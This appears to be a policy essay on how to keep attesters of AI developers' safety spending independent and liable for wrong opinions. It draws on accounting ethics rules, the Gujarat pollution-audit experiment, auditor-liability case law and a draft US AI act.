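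An attester is independent in fact if only the evidence influences its conclusion. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would trust it to be impartial. An attester can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a researcher who owns shares in the developer may still judge every project scrupulously, and a researcher with no ties to the developer may approve everything to avoid an argument. Nobody can observe an attester's state of mind, so independence rules mostly restrict things that outsiders can check, such as shares, fees and jobs.

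The international ethics code for accountants lists five threats to independence.

| Threat | How it arises | Example for a safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The attester gains or loses from its own conclusion | It owns the developer's shares |
| Self-review | The attester judges work it did earlier | It built the software that sorts the developer's research jobs |
| Advocacy | The attester has promoted the client's position | It lobbied for the developer's definition of safety research |
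| Familiarity | Long or close contact makes the attester too trusting | Its staff have shared an office with the researchers for three years |
| Intimidation | Someone puts pressure on the attester | The developer hints that it will end the attester's access |

Intimidation is a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for most accountants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues observe that even without threats, evaluators may soften their findings because they will need the developer's cooperation again.

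Safety spending also carries a self-review risk of its own, because a developer might count the cost of outside evaluation toward its safety share. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If a developer with a $10 billion annual research budget spent $200 million a year on evaluation, it would meet a fifth of a 10 percent safety minimum. An attester that received some of that money would be certifying its own fees as safety spending. The criteria should exclude payments to the attester or require someone else to check them.

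### Four hard cases

Suppose a researcher leaves the developer to join an evaluator and still fully owns $2 million of the developer's shares. If an adverse report lowered the share price by 2 percent, the researcher would lose $40,000. Selling the shares would remove that interest, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that employees usually cannot cash out their equity for some time.

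The researcher's career prospects may matter more than the shares. Suppose the developer would pay $600,000 a year more than the evaluator does, and an adverse report would cut the researcher's chance of a three-year job at the developer by ten percentage points. The expected loss is $180,000, more than four times the loss on the shares. The researcher may also have worked on some of the projects under review. A sensible rule would let the researcher explain how the developer's logs work, but bar them from classifying any projects until they have sold the shares, and from ever classifying projects from their own time at the developer.

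A nonprofit evaluator may own no shares in a developer but depend on a donor who owns some. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has been a major donor to AI safety nonprofits. Such a donor may want tough evaluations and never mention the developer. But if the donor supplies 40 percent of the evaluator's budget, the evaluator's staff will know that an adverse report would hurt the donor's investment. Independence rules for accountants deal poorly with this because accounting firms have clients rather than donors. A spending law could treat money from a donor with a large stake in the developer as money from the developer, and apply the same limits to it. Several years of funding that the donor could not withdraw would also help.

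Accenture illustrates the problem of an evaluator that sells services built on the developer's models. Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture practice dedicated to its Claude models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Nine months later it chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation work, and that separation may help. But a damaging finding could still hurt sales in the rest of Accenture, and Anthropic could retaliate there while leaving the evaluation contract in place.

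Accounting firms have similar ties. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. US securities rules generally bar an auditor of a listed company from having a direct business relationship with that company, other than as an ordinary customer. The AICPA's ethics code is looser for attestations other than financial audits, and usually lets a firm sell the client services unrelated to the subject of the attestation. An accounting firm might therefore attest to a developer's safety share while earning far more from other work for that developer. A spending law should close this gap, because the developer could use the larger contract as leverage over the firm.

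A developer's right to redact a report is harder to judge, because some redactions protect real secrets. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the report had left out, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. But METR's later report on Anthropic's research speed lost much of its key evidence to redaction.

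*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while evaluators keep editorial control and state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. For a safety share, the developer could reasonably redact what a project did, but it should not be able to redact the share itself, the amount in dispute or the attester's reasons for refusing a clean opinion. A regulator with access to the full report could check that the developer stayed within those limits.

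### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing who hires and pays auditors makes them more honest comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm that each plant chose and paid.

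Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

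The sample contained 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
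- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
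| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that they invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

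Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the reformed system. So the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme. This is encouraging for AI, where few experts are available to replace biased ones.

Six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the proportion of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so honest reports changed behaviour at the plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

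The experiment cannot show which reform caused the improvement, because every reformed plant got all three: random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks. The flat fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so higher pay may have contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each reform separately, and some might have failed alone. For example, if the central pool paid whichever auditor a plant chose, the plant could still shop for a lenient one, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checked could take the fee and invent the readings.

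The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, despite a falling trend. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed that year. Firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, apparently because they thought those plants might be checked next.

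The prices, dates and chip hours in a developer's safety spending report would be fairly easy to back-check, but the purpose of an experiment would not be. A second college can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, whereas the two experts in the earlier example agreed on only a third of the projects that either called safety research. Tying attesters' pay to agreement with a second expert would punish honest disagreement and teach them to guess the other's answer. Pay for accuracy should depend only on errors that are clear under the criteria, perhaps including failures to catch mislabelled projects that the regulator plants in the sample.

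The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Collusion would be easier among a few AI evaluators who all know one another. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt that certificates, term limits and threats of disqualification would be enough while developers still choose and pay their attesters.

### Bias in private judgement

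Many of the auditors in Gujarat were evidently lying. An attester of safety spending is more likely to face a project that could reasonably be classified as safety work or as something else, and may sincerely come to see it as the client does.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students valued a fictional company. Some played its buyer or seller, and others played the auditor of one side. All had the same information. The researchers then asked for a private estimate of the value impartial experts would give and offered a reward for accuracy, so the students had no reason to favour a client. The sellers' auditors still gave private estimates about 30 percent higher than the buyers' auditors.

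The researchers also gave 139 professional auditors several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. These auditors had no real client, fee or career at stake, so the bias could be larger in a real audit. But they also had no reputation to protect and no colleague reviewing their work, both of which could reduce the bias.

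Credit rating, which also involves judgement, offers some evidence from real markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Another study they cite found that within one agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

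A spending law's penalties for false reports do little to correct an attester who believes the report. Separating the people who judge the spending from those who work closely with the developer should work better. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who are not embedded with a developer periodically review the findings of those who are. An attester could go further and have someone who has never met the developer's staff classify a sample of projects from the records alone. If the embedded team accepted many more of the projects as safety research than this reviewer did, it might know something useful that the records left out, or it might have become too sympathetic to the developer. The team and the reviewer would have to explain each difference.

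### Experts who could work for the developer

Independent attesters may be especially hard to find in AI, because judging what a training experiment was for takes experience of training large models. Most people with that experience have worked for a leading developer, could go to work for one, or own shares in one. The sums are large, and the laboratory evidence suggests that even small loyalties bias sincere judgements. If all of this is true, no one is both competent to attest to a safety share and independent.

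In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI probably employed only a few hundred people. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and that the two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator with no shares in a developer might accept a doubtful project as safety research because everyone in the same circle calls it that. Ownership rules would not detect this, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure it.

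But accountants also leave to work for their clients, and the law restricts particular people in response rather than the whole profession. The pool of qualified people is also wider for some parts of the work, because only borderline projects need the scarcest experts. Many engineers who have never trained a leading model could test whether the chip logs are complete, and an academic could spot a project that never tested for the danger it claimed to study.

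Someone who left OpenAI could still check Anthropic's spending, because a conflict with one developer is not a conflict with all of them. However, any OpenAI shares they still held would give them a reason to find fault. Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, but they do not mention equity in rivals. Because the industry has only about six leading developers, the rule should probably cover rivals too, even though fewer people would then be eligible.

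The argument is therefore a good reason to choose carefully who decides the borderline projects, but it does not show that independent attestation is impossible. Excluding people with conflicts of interest is still a particular problem in AI, because an evaluator with 20 staff may lose the only person who understands a developer's training system, whereas a large accounting firm can replace a conflicted partner with another.

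### Ownership limits and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules for audits of AI developers' safety practices. The closest legal comparison is the rules for auditors of listed companies' accounts, which would not automatically apply to an attester of safety spending.

| | Brundage and colleagues | Rules for auditors of listed companies | Cost in competence if applied to AI |
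|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Lead auditors hold none directly; others disclose theirs | In the US, nobody on the audit team may hold any directly, nor may their immediate family | Loses recent employees who cannot sell |
| Changing jobs | Cooling-off periods in both directions, of unspecified length | In the US, a one-year wait before an audit team member takes a senior financial reporting job at the client | Loses recent knowledge and deters recruits |
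| Dependence on one client | No material dependence, but the usual 10 or 15 percent benchmarks may be too low | International ethics rules require extra safeguards above 15 percent of fees for two years running | Favours large firms over specialists |
| Consulting | Strict separation from assurance work | US law bans listed services, such as designing the client's financial systems | Loses income that could support more experts |

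The proposal is looser on shares because a complete ban might leave too few auditors. If a long cooling-off period is impractical, Brundage and colleagues would also let recent employees of a developer serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical role. That may work for an audit of a whole company, in which one subcontractor tests one safeguard. But in a spending attestation, a subcontractor with a narrow role, such as classifying projects, can decide the result. The result could then depend on someone who holds $2 million in shares, even if the lead auditor who signs the report holds none.

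The legal rules have a similar weakness. They let an auditor use an expert with ties to the client if the auditor tests the expert's work more thoroughly, but an accountant who cannot read training code can hardly do that. For safety spending, the ban on owning shares should cover everyone who classifies projects, whether they are employees, subcontractors or outside experts.

Whether a stricter rule improves the attestation depends on both of DeAngelo's probabilities, that the team recognises a misclassified project and that it reports one it has recognised. As an invented example, suppose a team that includes former employees of the developer recognises half of the misclassified projects and reports 70 percent of those, or 35 percent of the total. Without them, the team recognises only a quarter but reports 95 percent of those, or about 24 percent of the total. If former employees of other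 developers replaced them, and the team recognised 45 percent and reported 90 percent of those, it would report about 41 percent of the total. In this example a ban improves the attestation only if the team can recruit replacements, which is why a ban should come with money to do so.

Under US securities rules, someone who moves from a company to its auditor must stay out of audits covering any period when they worked at the company. Under a similar rule for AI safety spending, a researcher who left a developer in June 2026 could help check its spending for 2027 but not for 2026. This would prevent the most obvious self-review while losing little knowledge. A two-year cooling-off period would offer more protection against old loyalties, but AI training methods could change a great deal in that time.

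A waiting period for moves in the other direction, from evaluator to developer, does more to reduce the career incentive in the earlier example. If the researcher could not join the developer for two years after signing a report, they would gain less by pleasing it. But good researchers might then refuse to become attesters. The evaluator could pay them during the wait, which would raise the cost of each attestation but keep more of them willing to do the work.

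In such a small industry, a specialist evaluator could struggle to stay within limits on fees from a single client. If it earned all its income in equal shares from six developers, each would provide 16.7 percent, above the 15 percent benchmark. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below the benchmark. A large accounting firm would meet the limit easily, even if its AI team depended entirely on one developer. The limit should apply to the unit that does the work as well as to the whole firm, with a higher threshold for specialists.

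### Pooled funding and assigned attesters

A common fund could remove the attester's dependence on fees from a single developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors. Contributions would be largely voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying.

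Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make contributions compulsory. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan, and an administrator would compare prices only among bidders with adequate skills and security. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, never for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

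Developers disagree about how much auditor independence to accept. Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's plan would let each developer hire its own auditor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

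Paying attesters from a pooled fund lowers their competence only slightly, as long as the fund pays enough. A fund that offered $300,000 for work costing $1 million would invite the kind of cheap audit that plants in Gujarat used to buy. But a developer could still intimidate an attester by shutting it out, even if a fund pays it, so the law would also have to give the attester a right to see the records.

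Having a regulator assign the attester goes further, because the developer can no longer reward a lenient attester with another contract. South Korea already does this for financial audits. Under a rule in effect since 2020, most listed companies there choose their own auditor for six years and then must use one the regulator appoints for the next three.

A newly assigned attester has to learn the developer's systems, which leaves less time for classifying jobs. Suppose an attester had 140 working days a year, about as many as METR's study at Anthropic took, and spent 60 of them learning a new developer's logs and code before classifying one selected job a day. It would classify 80 jobs in its first year and, if its knowledge stayed current, 140 in each later year. In the earlier example of $200 million of mislabelled research, the estimate would be uncertain by about $54 million either way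 in the first year and $41 million afterwards. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better for financial audits.

Three years seems a reasonable compromise for safety spending, with a second attester rechecking a small random sample each year. The regulator would also have to match attesters to developers. If only five organisations could do the work and three had conflicts with a particular developer, a random draw would choose between the remaining two, and the developer could probably guess which one it would get next.

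## Liability for a wrong attestation

An attester that might have to pay for a wrong report has a reason to check more carefully before signing, even if the developer chose it and pays its fee. But courts make attesters pay only in limited circumstances, usually to people who can prove that the report cost them money. Those conditions are hard to meet when the error is an overstated safety share.

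### Wrong, negligent and knowingly false opinions

An opinion is wrong if the figure contains a material error. It is also negligent if a reasonably careful attester would have found the error. It is knowingly false if the attester knew about the error, or knew it had no basis for an opinion, and signed anyway.

In the worked example, the developer counted $240 million of a post-training run as safety spending when the chip logs supported only $80 million. Suppose an attester gives the report a clean opinion. If the developer forged the logs so well that no ordinary test would expose them, the opinion is wrong but the attester is probably not liable. If genuine logs were available and the attester never opened them, it was probably negligent. If it read them and kept quiet about the discrepancy to keep the client, it committed fraud.

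Negligence is hard to prove without agreed standards, because the person suing normally needs another professional to testify about what a careful professional would have done. An accountant could easily explain how to check the price of a chip hour. But there are no common rules on how much evidence is enough to establish an experiment's purpose, and an attester could probably find a respected researcher to defend its classification. Vague criteria therefore protect careless attesters as well as opportunistic developers.

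An attester also normally states that it followed certain standards, and this statement may be easier to disprove than an opinion about research. In 2024 a US federal appeals court revived a claim against BDO, the auditor of the insurer AmTrust, for allegedly declaring before it had finished the work that its audit met the standards.

### Clients and other people who rely on the report

The developer is the attester's client and can sue the attester for breach of contract or professional negligence. Suppose the developer makes an honest mistake about chip prices, the attester misses it, and a regulator later fines the developer $1 million. The developer could try to recover the fine from the attester, although their contract might cap damages at the attester's fee. A developer that deliberately misled its attester would have a much weaker case. In 2010 New York's highest court confirmed that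 a company generally cannot recover from its auditor for a fraud that its own managers committed on its behalf.

Other people who rely on a report find it harder to sue for negligence because of *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. The accounting firm Touche had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was secretly insolvent, and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to lenders and others. Ultramares, a finance company, lent the importer money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Ultramares could not sue for negligence alone, because one careless mistake could then make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud if the audit was so poor that the accountants could not have genuinely believed the result.

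Many American states use a somewhat wider rule from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Third parties can sue for negligence if they belong to a limited group that the attester knew would receive the report and they lost money relying on it in the kind of transaction the attester expected it to influence. A bank that received the attestation before lending to the developer might qualify, but someone who read it online probably would not.

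Under Section 552, anyone with a public duty to provide information can also be liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. That class could be very large if a spending law required the attester itself to report to the public. But this liability covers only financial loss in the transactions the duty is meant to protect, so it would not help someone injured by an unsafe model.

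English law also looks at what a report was for. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares in the electronics firm Fidelity after seeing audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. It claimed that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty of care, because the audit was meant to help existing shareholders oversee the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. An attestation of a safety share would presumably be meant to show a regulator whether the developer had obeyed the law. Under *Caparo*, an investor who used it to choose investments would struggle to sue for negligence, and the regulator would have no financial loss to recover.

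### Where the figure appears

American investors have stronger rights if the figure appears in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, an attester that agrees to be named as the expert behind a figure can be liable to people who bought those shares if the figure is materially false. The buyers do not have to prove negligence or, usually, show that they read the document. The attester can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the figure.

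The damages could be far larger than the fee. Suppose investors buy $10 billion of stock in the offering and the price falls 2 percent when the developer corrects its safety share. Their damages could be $200 million, minus any part of the fall that the attester can show had another cause.

Honest opinions get some protection even under section 11. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. An attester might therefore be liable if it attested to $500 million of spending on safety experiments without disclosing that nobody on its team had read any code.

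Elsewhere, investors would mainly rely on Rule 10b-5, the general American ban on securities fraud. It applies to any statement in connection with buying or selling securities, including one on a company's website, but investors must prove that the attester acted knowingly or recklessly and that its false statement caused their loss. They cannot sue an attester simply for helping the developer mislead them, although the SEC can.

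| Where the safety share appears | Who could most plausibly sue the attester | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement, with the attester named as expert | Buyers of the registered shares | Whether the figure was materially false and the attester can prove it took reasonable care |
| Registration statement, with no expert named | Nobody under section 11, though the company itself would be liable | Whether the attester made a fraudulent statement of its own |
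| Company website, with the attester's signed report | Investors, or a lender the attester knew would rely on it | Fraud or recklessness for investors, negligence for the lender |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The state | The penalties in the spending law |

Anthropic published its 6 percent estimate on its website without an attester's signature. The company could have given investors a safety figure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its first public sale of shares. The cover describes a commitment to AI safety but gives no amount for safety spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from a close reading, including compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, and none is a safety budget. The filing could still contain a figure that the list omits. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's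 willingness to bear real costs for safety.

Even if the filing contains a safety figure, the auditor's report would cover it only if it were part of the financial statements or their notes. American accounting rules require companies to disclose total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety. A safety percentage in the description of the business would normally fall outside the auditor's opinion, but an investor who saw both in the same document could easily assume the figure had been audited.

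The SEC has considered how much liability to impose on people who attest to technical figures. In March 2024 it adopted climate rules that would have required many larger listed companies to report material greenhouse gas emissions and later to obtain limited assurance on them. The attester had to be independent and an expert in emissions, but did not have to be an accountant. The SEC exempted limited assurance reports from section 11 expert liability, partly because attesters might otherwise have refused the work or charged much more. The exemption did not cover the reasonable assurance that the largest companies would eventually have needed.

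Those rules have never taken effect. The SEC suspended them in April 2024 while opponents challenged them in court, and stopped defending them in March 2025. A federal appeals court paused the case in September 2025. On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to withdraw the rules, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that the withdrawal would cover all the rules, including the attestation requirements. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the challengers asked the court in May to strike the rules down or resume the case, and notes that the court could dismiss the case as moot if the SEC finishes withdrawing the rules.

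The withdrawal was still a proposal in early August, when public pension managers were urging the SEC to drop the plan (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The SEC appears to have made no final decision by December, so nobody knows whether the exemption would have attracted more attesters or made them less careful.

A similar exemption for safety spending would inadvertently give attesters a reason to offer limited assurance instead of a full examination, and developers a reason to buy it.

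### Who can prove a loss

Suppose the developer reported a safety share of 10.4 percent when the true share was 6.8 percent, which means it spent $320 million less on safety than the law required. The people most affected are probably members of the public who face a slightly more dangerous model, but they have lost no money and may never know that their risk increased.

If the model later injures someone, that person would have to prove that the auditor's wrong opinion contributed to the injury. They would need to show that a correct opinion would have led the developer to spend the missing $320 million, that researchers would have used the money to find the relevant flaw, and that the developer would have fixed it in time. A court might accept that more safety research generally reduces risk and still find no proof that it would have prevented this injury.

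Investors can measure their losses more easily, but they may not have any. If the developer used the money meant for safety to build a better product, the false report could have made its shares more valuable. The fine might also be tiny compared with the company's value. A rival that obeyed the law could have lost customers to that product, but its negligence claim would probably fail because the attester did not write the report to guide the rival's business.

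Anthropic's legal form shows the same gap between the people a company affects and the people who can sue. It is a public benefit corporation and, according to its registration statement, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance. In a listed company, they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by the company's conduct cannot bring this suit unless they own enough shares.

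A government can act against a certifier without proving that anyone suffered a loss. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites. According to the Commission, TRUSTe said that it rechecked the sites every year but skipped more than 1,000 of those checks. Individual visitors would have struggled to show that a skipped check had harmed them. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which was less than $200 per skipped check and probably less than many of the checks would have cost.

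Legislators could also define the loss in advance. If developers owed any shortfall to a safety research fund, much as health insurers owe rebates, a wrong opinion would cost the fund a specific amount, $320 million in this example. The law could let the fund recover part of that amount from a negligent attester if the developer did not pay. This would avoid arguments about which accident the research might have prevented.

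### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland faced claims from people who could identify their injuries. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. European law required an outside certifier, called a notified body, to approve the company's quality system, and TÜV Rheinland did so from 1997 until French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

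TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory several times, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. An accountant might have checked those records routinely, but TÜV Rheinland's expertise was in products and manufacturing systems.

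In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to determine whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, although in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body.

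A court in Toulon, France, held the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court reopened the matter in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. That was 11 years after the fraud became public, so liability was a slow and uncertain deterrent even with thousands of claimants.

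The case shows that a technical certifier can owe a duty to people who never hired it. But these patients had implanted devices that the certification system existed to make safe, and the public has a much weaker connection to a percentage in a spending report. The case is more useful as a guide to handling warning signs. If a developer moved $60 million of product research into safety in late December, an attester that accepted the change without further checks would have a weak defense even under the European court's fairly lenient rule.

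### The Great American AI Act draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a proposed US federal law, would limit claims against the licensed private verifiers who would regularly audit large AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes these verifiers as "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited", but the clause covers only claims for loss related to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model that the verifier audited while licensed.

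The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of the ways the draft lists, such as a model helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The one exception would let people sue over death or serious physical injury if they show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused it. Negligence would not be enough. The draft takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers and distributors of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It also keeps some of that law's wording, so a complaint would have to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used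 by" the injured person. That wording makes no sense for an AI audit, and Congress would presumably correct it.

The required audits cover the developer's compliance with the draft's transparency and audit rules, and whether its safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, but not its spending. A developer could bring spending into the audit by making a spending commitment in its framework, as under the Illinois law. But the immunity depends on whether the verifier was licensed and audited the model, not on which of its reports was wrong, so it could protect a verifier that wrongly attested to the developer's safety share in a separate report.

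| Claim after a false report on safety spending | Would a licensed verifier that audited the model be immune? |
|---|---|
| Investors lose money when the developer corrects the figure | No, because no catastrophe has occurred |
| A regulator fines the developer, which sues the verifier | No |
| A model causes a catastrophe, and injured people blame the lack of safety spending | Yes, unless they can prove willful misconduct |
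| The same catastrophe causes property damage or a fall in the share price | Probably, even if the verifier lied |

As worded, the immunity clause would bar investors' claims for financial losses from a catastrophe, because it covers all claims "relating to" a catastrophe and excepts only death and serious physical injury. A court might still read the clause more narrowly for investors, since their complaint would be about a false financial statement. An accounting firm that attested to the same figure without a verifier's licence would have no immunity. Developers and attesters would therefore have an incentive to combine the spending report with the licensed audit, even if a separate accounting firm could do the work better.

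The draft prohibits auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their audit reports, but its civil penalties apply only to developers. The government could revoke a dishonest verifier's licence, and could probably prosecute it under existing law for lying to a federal agency. Honest but careless verifiers would have less to fear. The audit provisions, including the immunity, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The immunity could protect verifiers while they establish themselves, but it would also give them less reason to be careful in those early years, when their methods would be least reliable.

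Injured people could still sue the developer, because the draft leaves existing common-law claims intact, according to the official summary. A large developer could also pay far more than an evaluator with 20 staff. These are reasonable grounds for limiting verifiers' liability for the catastrophe itself, but not for protecting them from claims about their own false statements.

### When liability pays for better testing

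Suppose an attester could spend another $2 million on testing and so reduce its chance of giving a wrong opinion from 10 percent to 4 percent. If it had to pay an amount L for every wrong opinion, the testing would reduce its expected payments by 6 percent of L. Liability alone would justify the testing only if:

0.06 × L > $2 million, so L > $33.3 million

If liability were below about $33 million per wrong opinion, an attester that cared only about money would skip the testing and accept the risk. Concern for its reputation, professional pride and fear of a regulator might still lead it to do more.

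The extra testing would probably be worth its cost to the public. If each wrong opinion concealed a $320 million shortfall that a correct one would have made the developer make up, the testing would add an average of $19.2 million to safety spending. Under ordinary law, nobody can sue the attester over the loss of that benefit, so the attester has little financial reason to provide it.

Most wrong opinions would not lead to a payment, because some would never come to light and some claims would fail in court. The payments that are made would therefore need to be larger.

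| Circumstances | Payment needed to justify the $2 million |
|---|---|
| The attester pays for every wrong opinion | $33 million |
| It pays for one wrong opinion in five | $167 million |
| It pays for every wrong opinion, but insurance covers 90 percent and the premium never changes | $333 million |
| It pays only for negligence, and careful attesters do not normally do the extra testing | No amount is enough |

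Under a negligence rule, professional standards matter as much as the size of the damages, because an attester that skips extra testing still counts as careful unless the standards require it. If they do, the attester risks paying for the errors the testing would have found. A regulator could strengthen the incentive by requiring an expert to read the code for every large project, without changing the liability rules.

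Large damages also do little to deter an organisation that cannot pay them. An uninsured evaluator with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, so the testing would reduce its expected losses by no more than $300,000. Compulsory insurance would make the money available, but to be deterred, the evaluator would still need to bear part of each claim or face a higher premium for careless work. An insurer might reasonably ask to see the evaluator's testing methods before offering cover.

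Liability can also make attesters too cautious. An attester may have to pay if it accepts product research as safety work, but it is much less likely to pay for wrongly rejecting real safety research. This gives it a reason to reject mixed projects, including research that makes a commercial model less deceptive, and gives developers a reason to fund fewer of them. The law should make the two kinds of error similarly costly to the attester, or at least give developers a quick way to appeal.

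### When attesters and insurers leave

Attesters can also respond to liability by refusing the work, as credit rating agencies did in 2010. An SEC rule had exempted them from section 11 expert liability. When Congress abolished the exemption that July, the main agencies refused to let companies include their ratings in registration statements. SEC rules required those statements to include ratings for some bonds backed by loans, so new public sales of those bonds stalled. Within days, SEC staff agreed not to act against companies that left the ratings out, and the agencies avoided the new liability.

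The rating agencies had a strong position because issuers had few alternatives, and AI attesters could have a similar position because they are scarce. If most of them refused to sign, legislators would probably have to weaken the liability or postpone the spending rule. Large accounting firms could bear more risk, but Arthur Andersen's collapse has left regulators wary of penalties that might destroy another firm.

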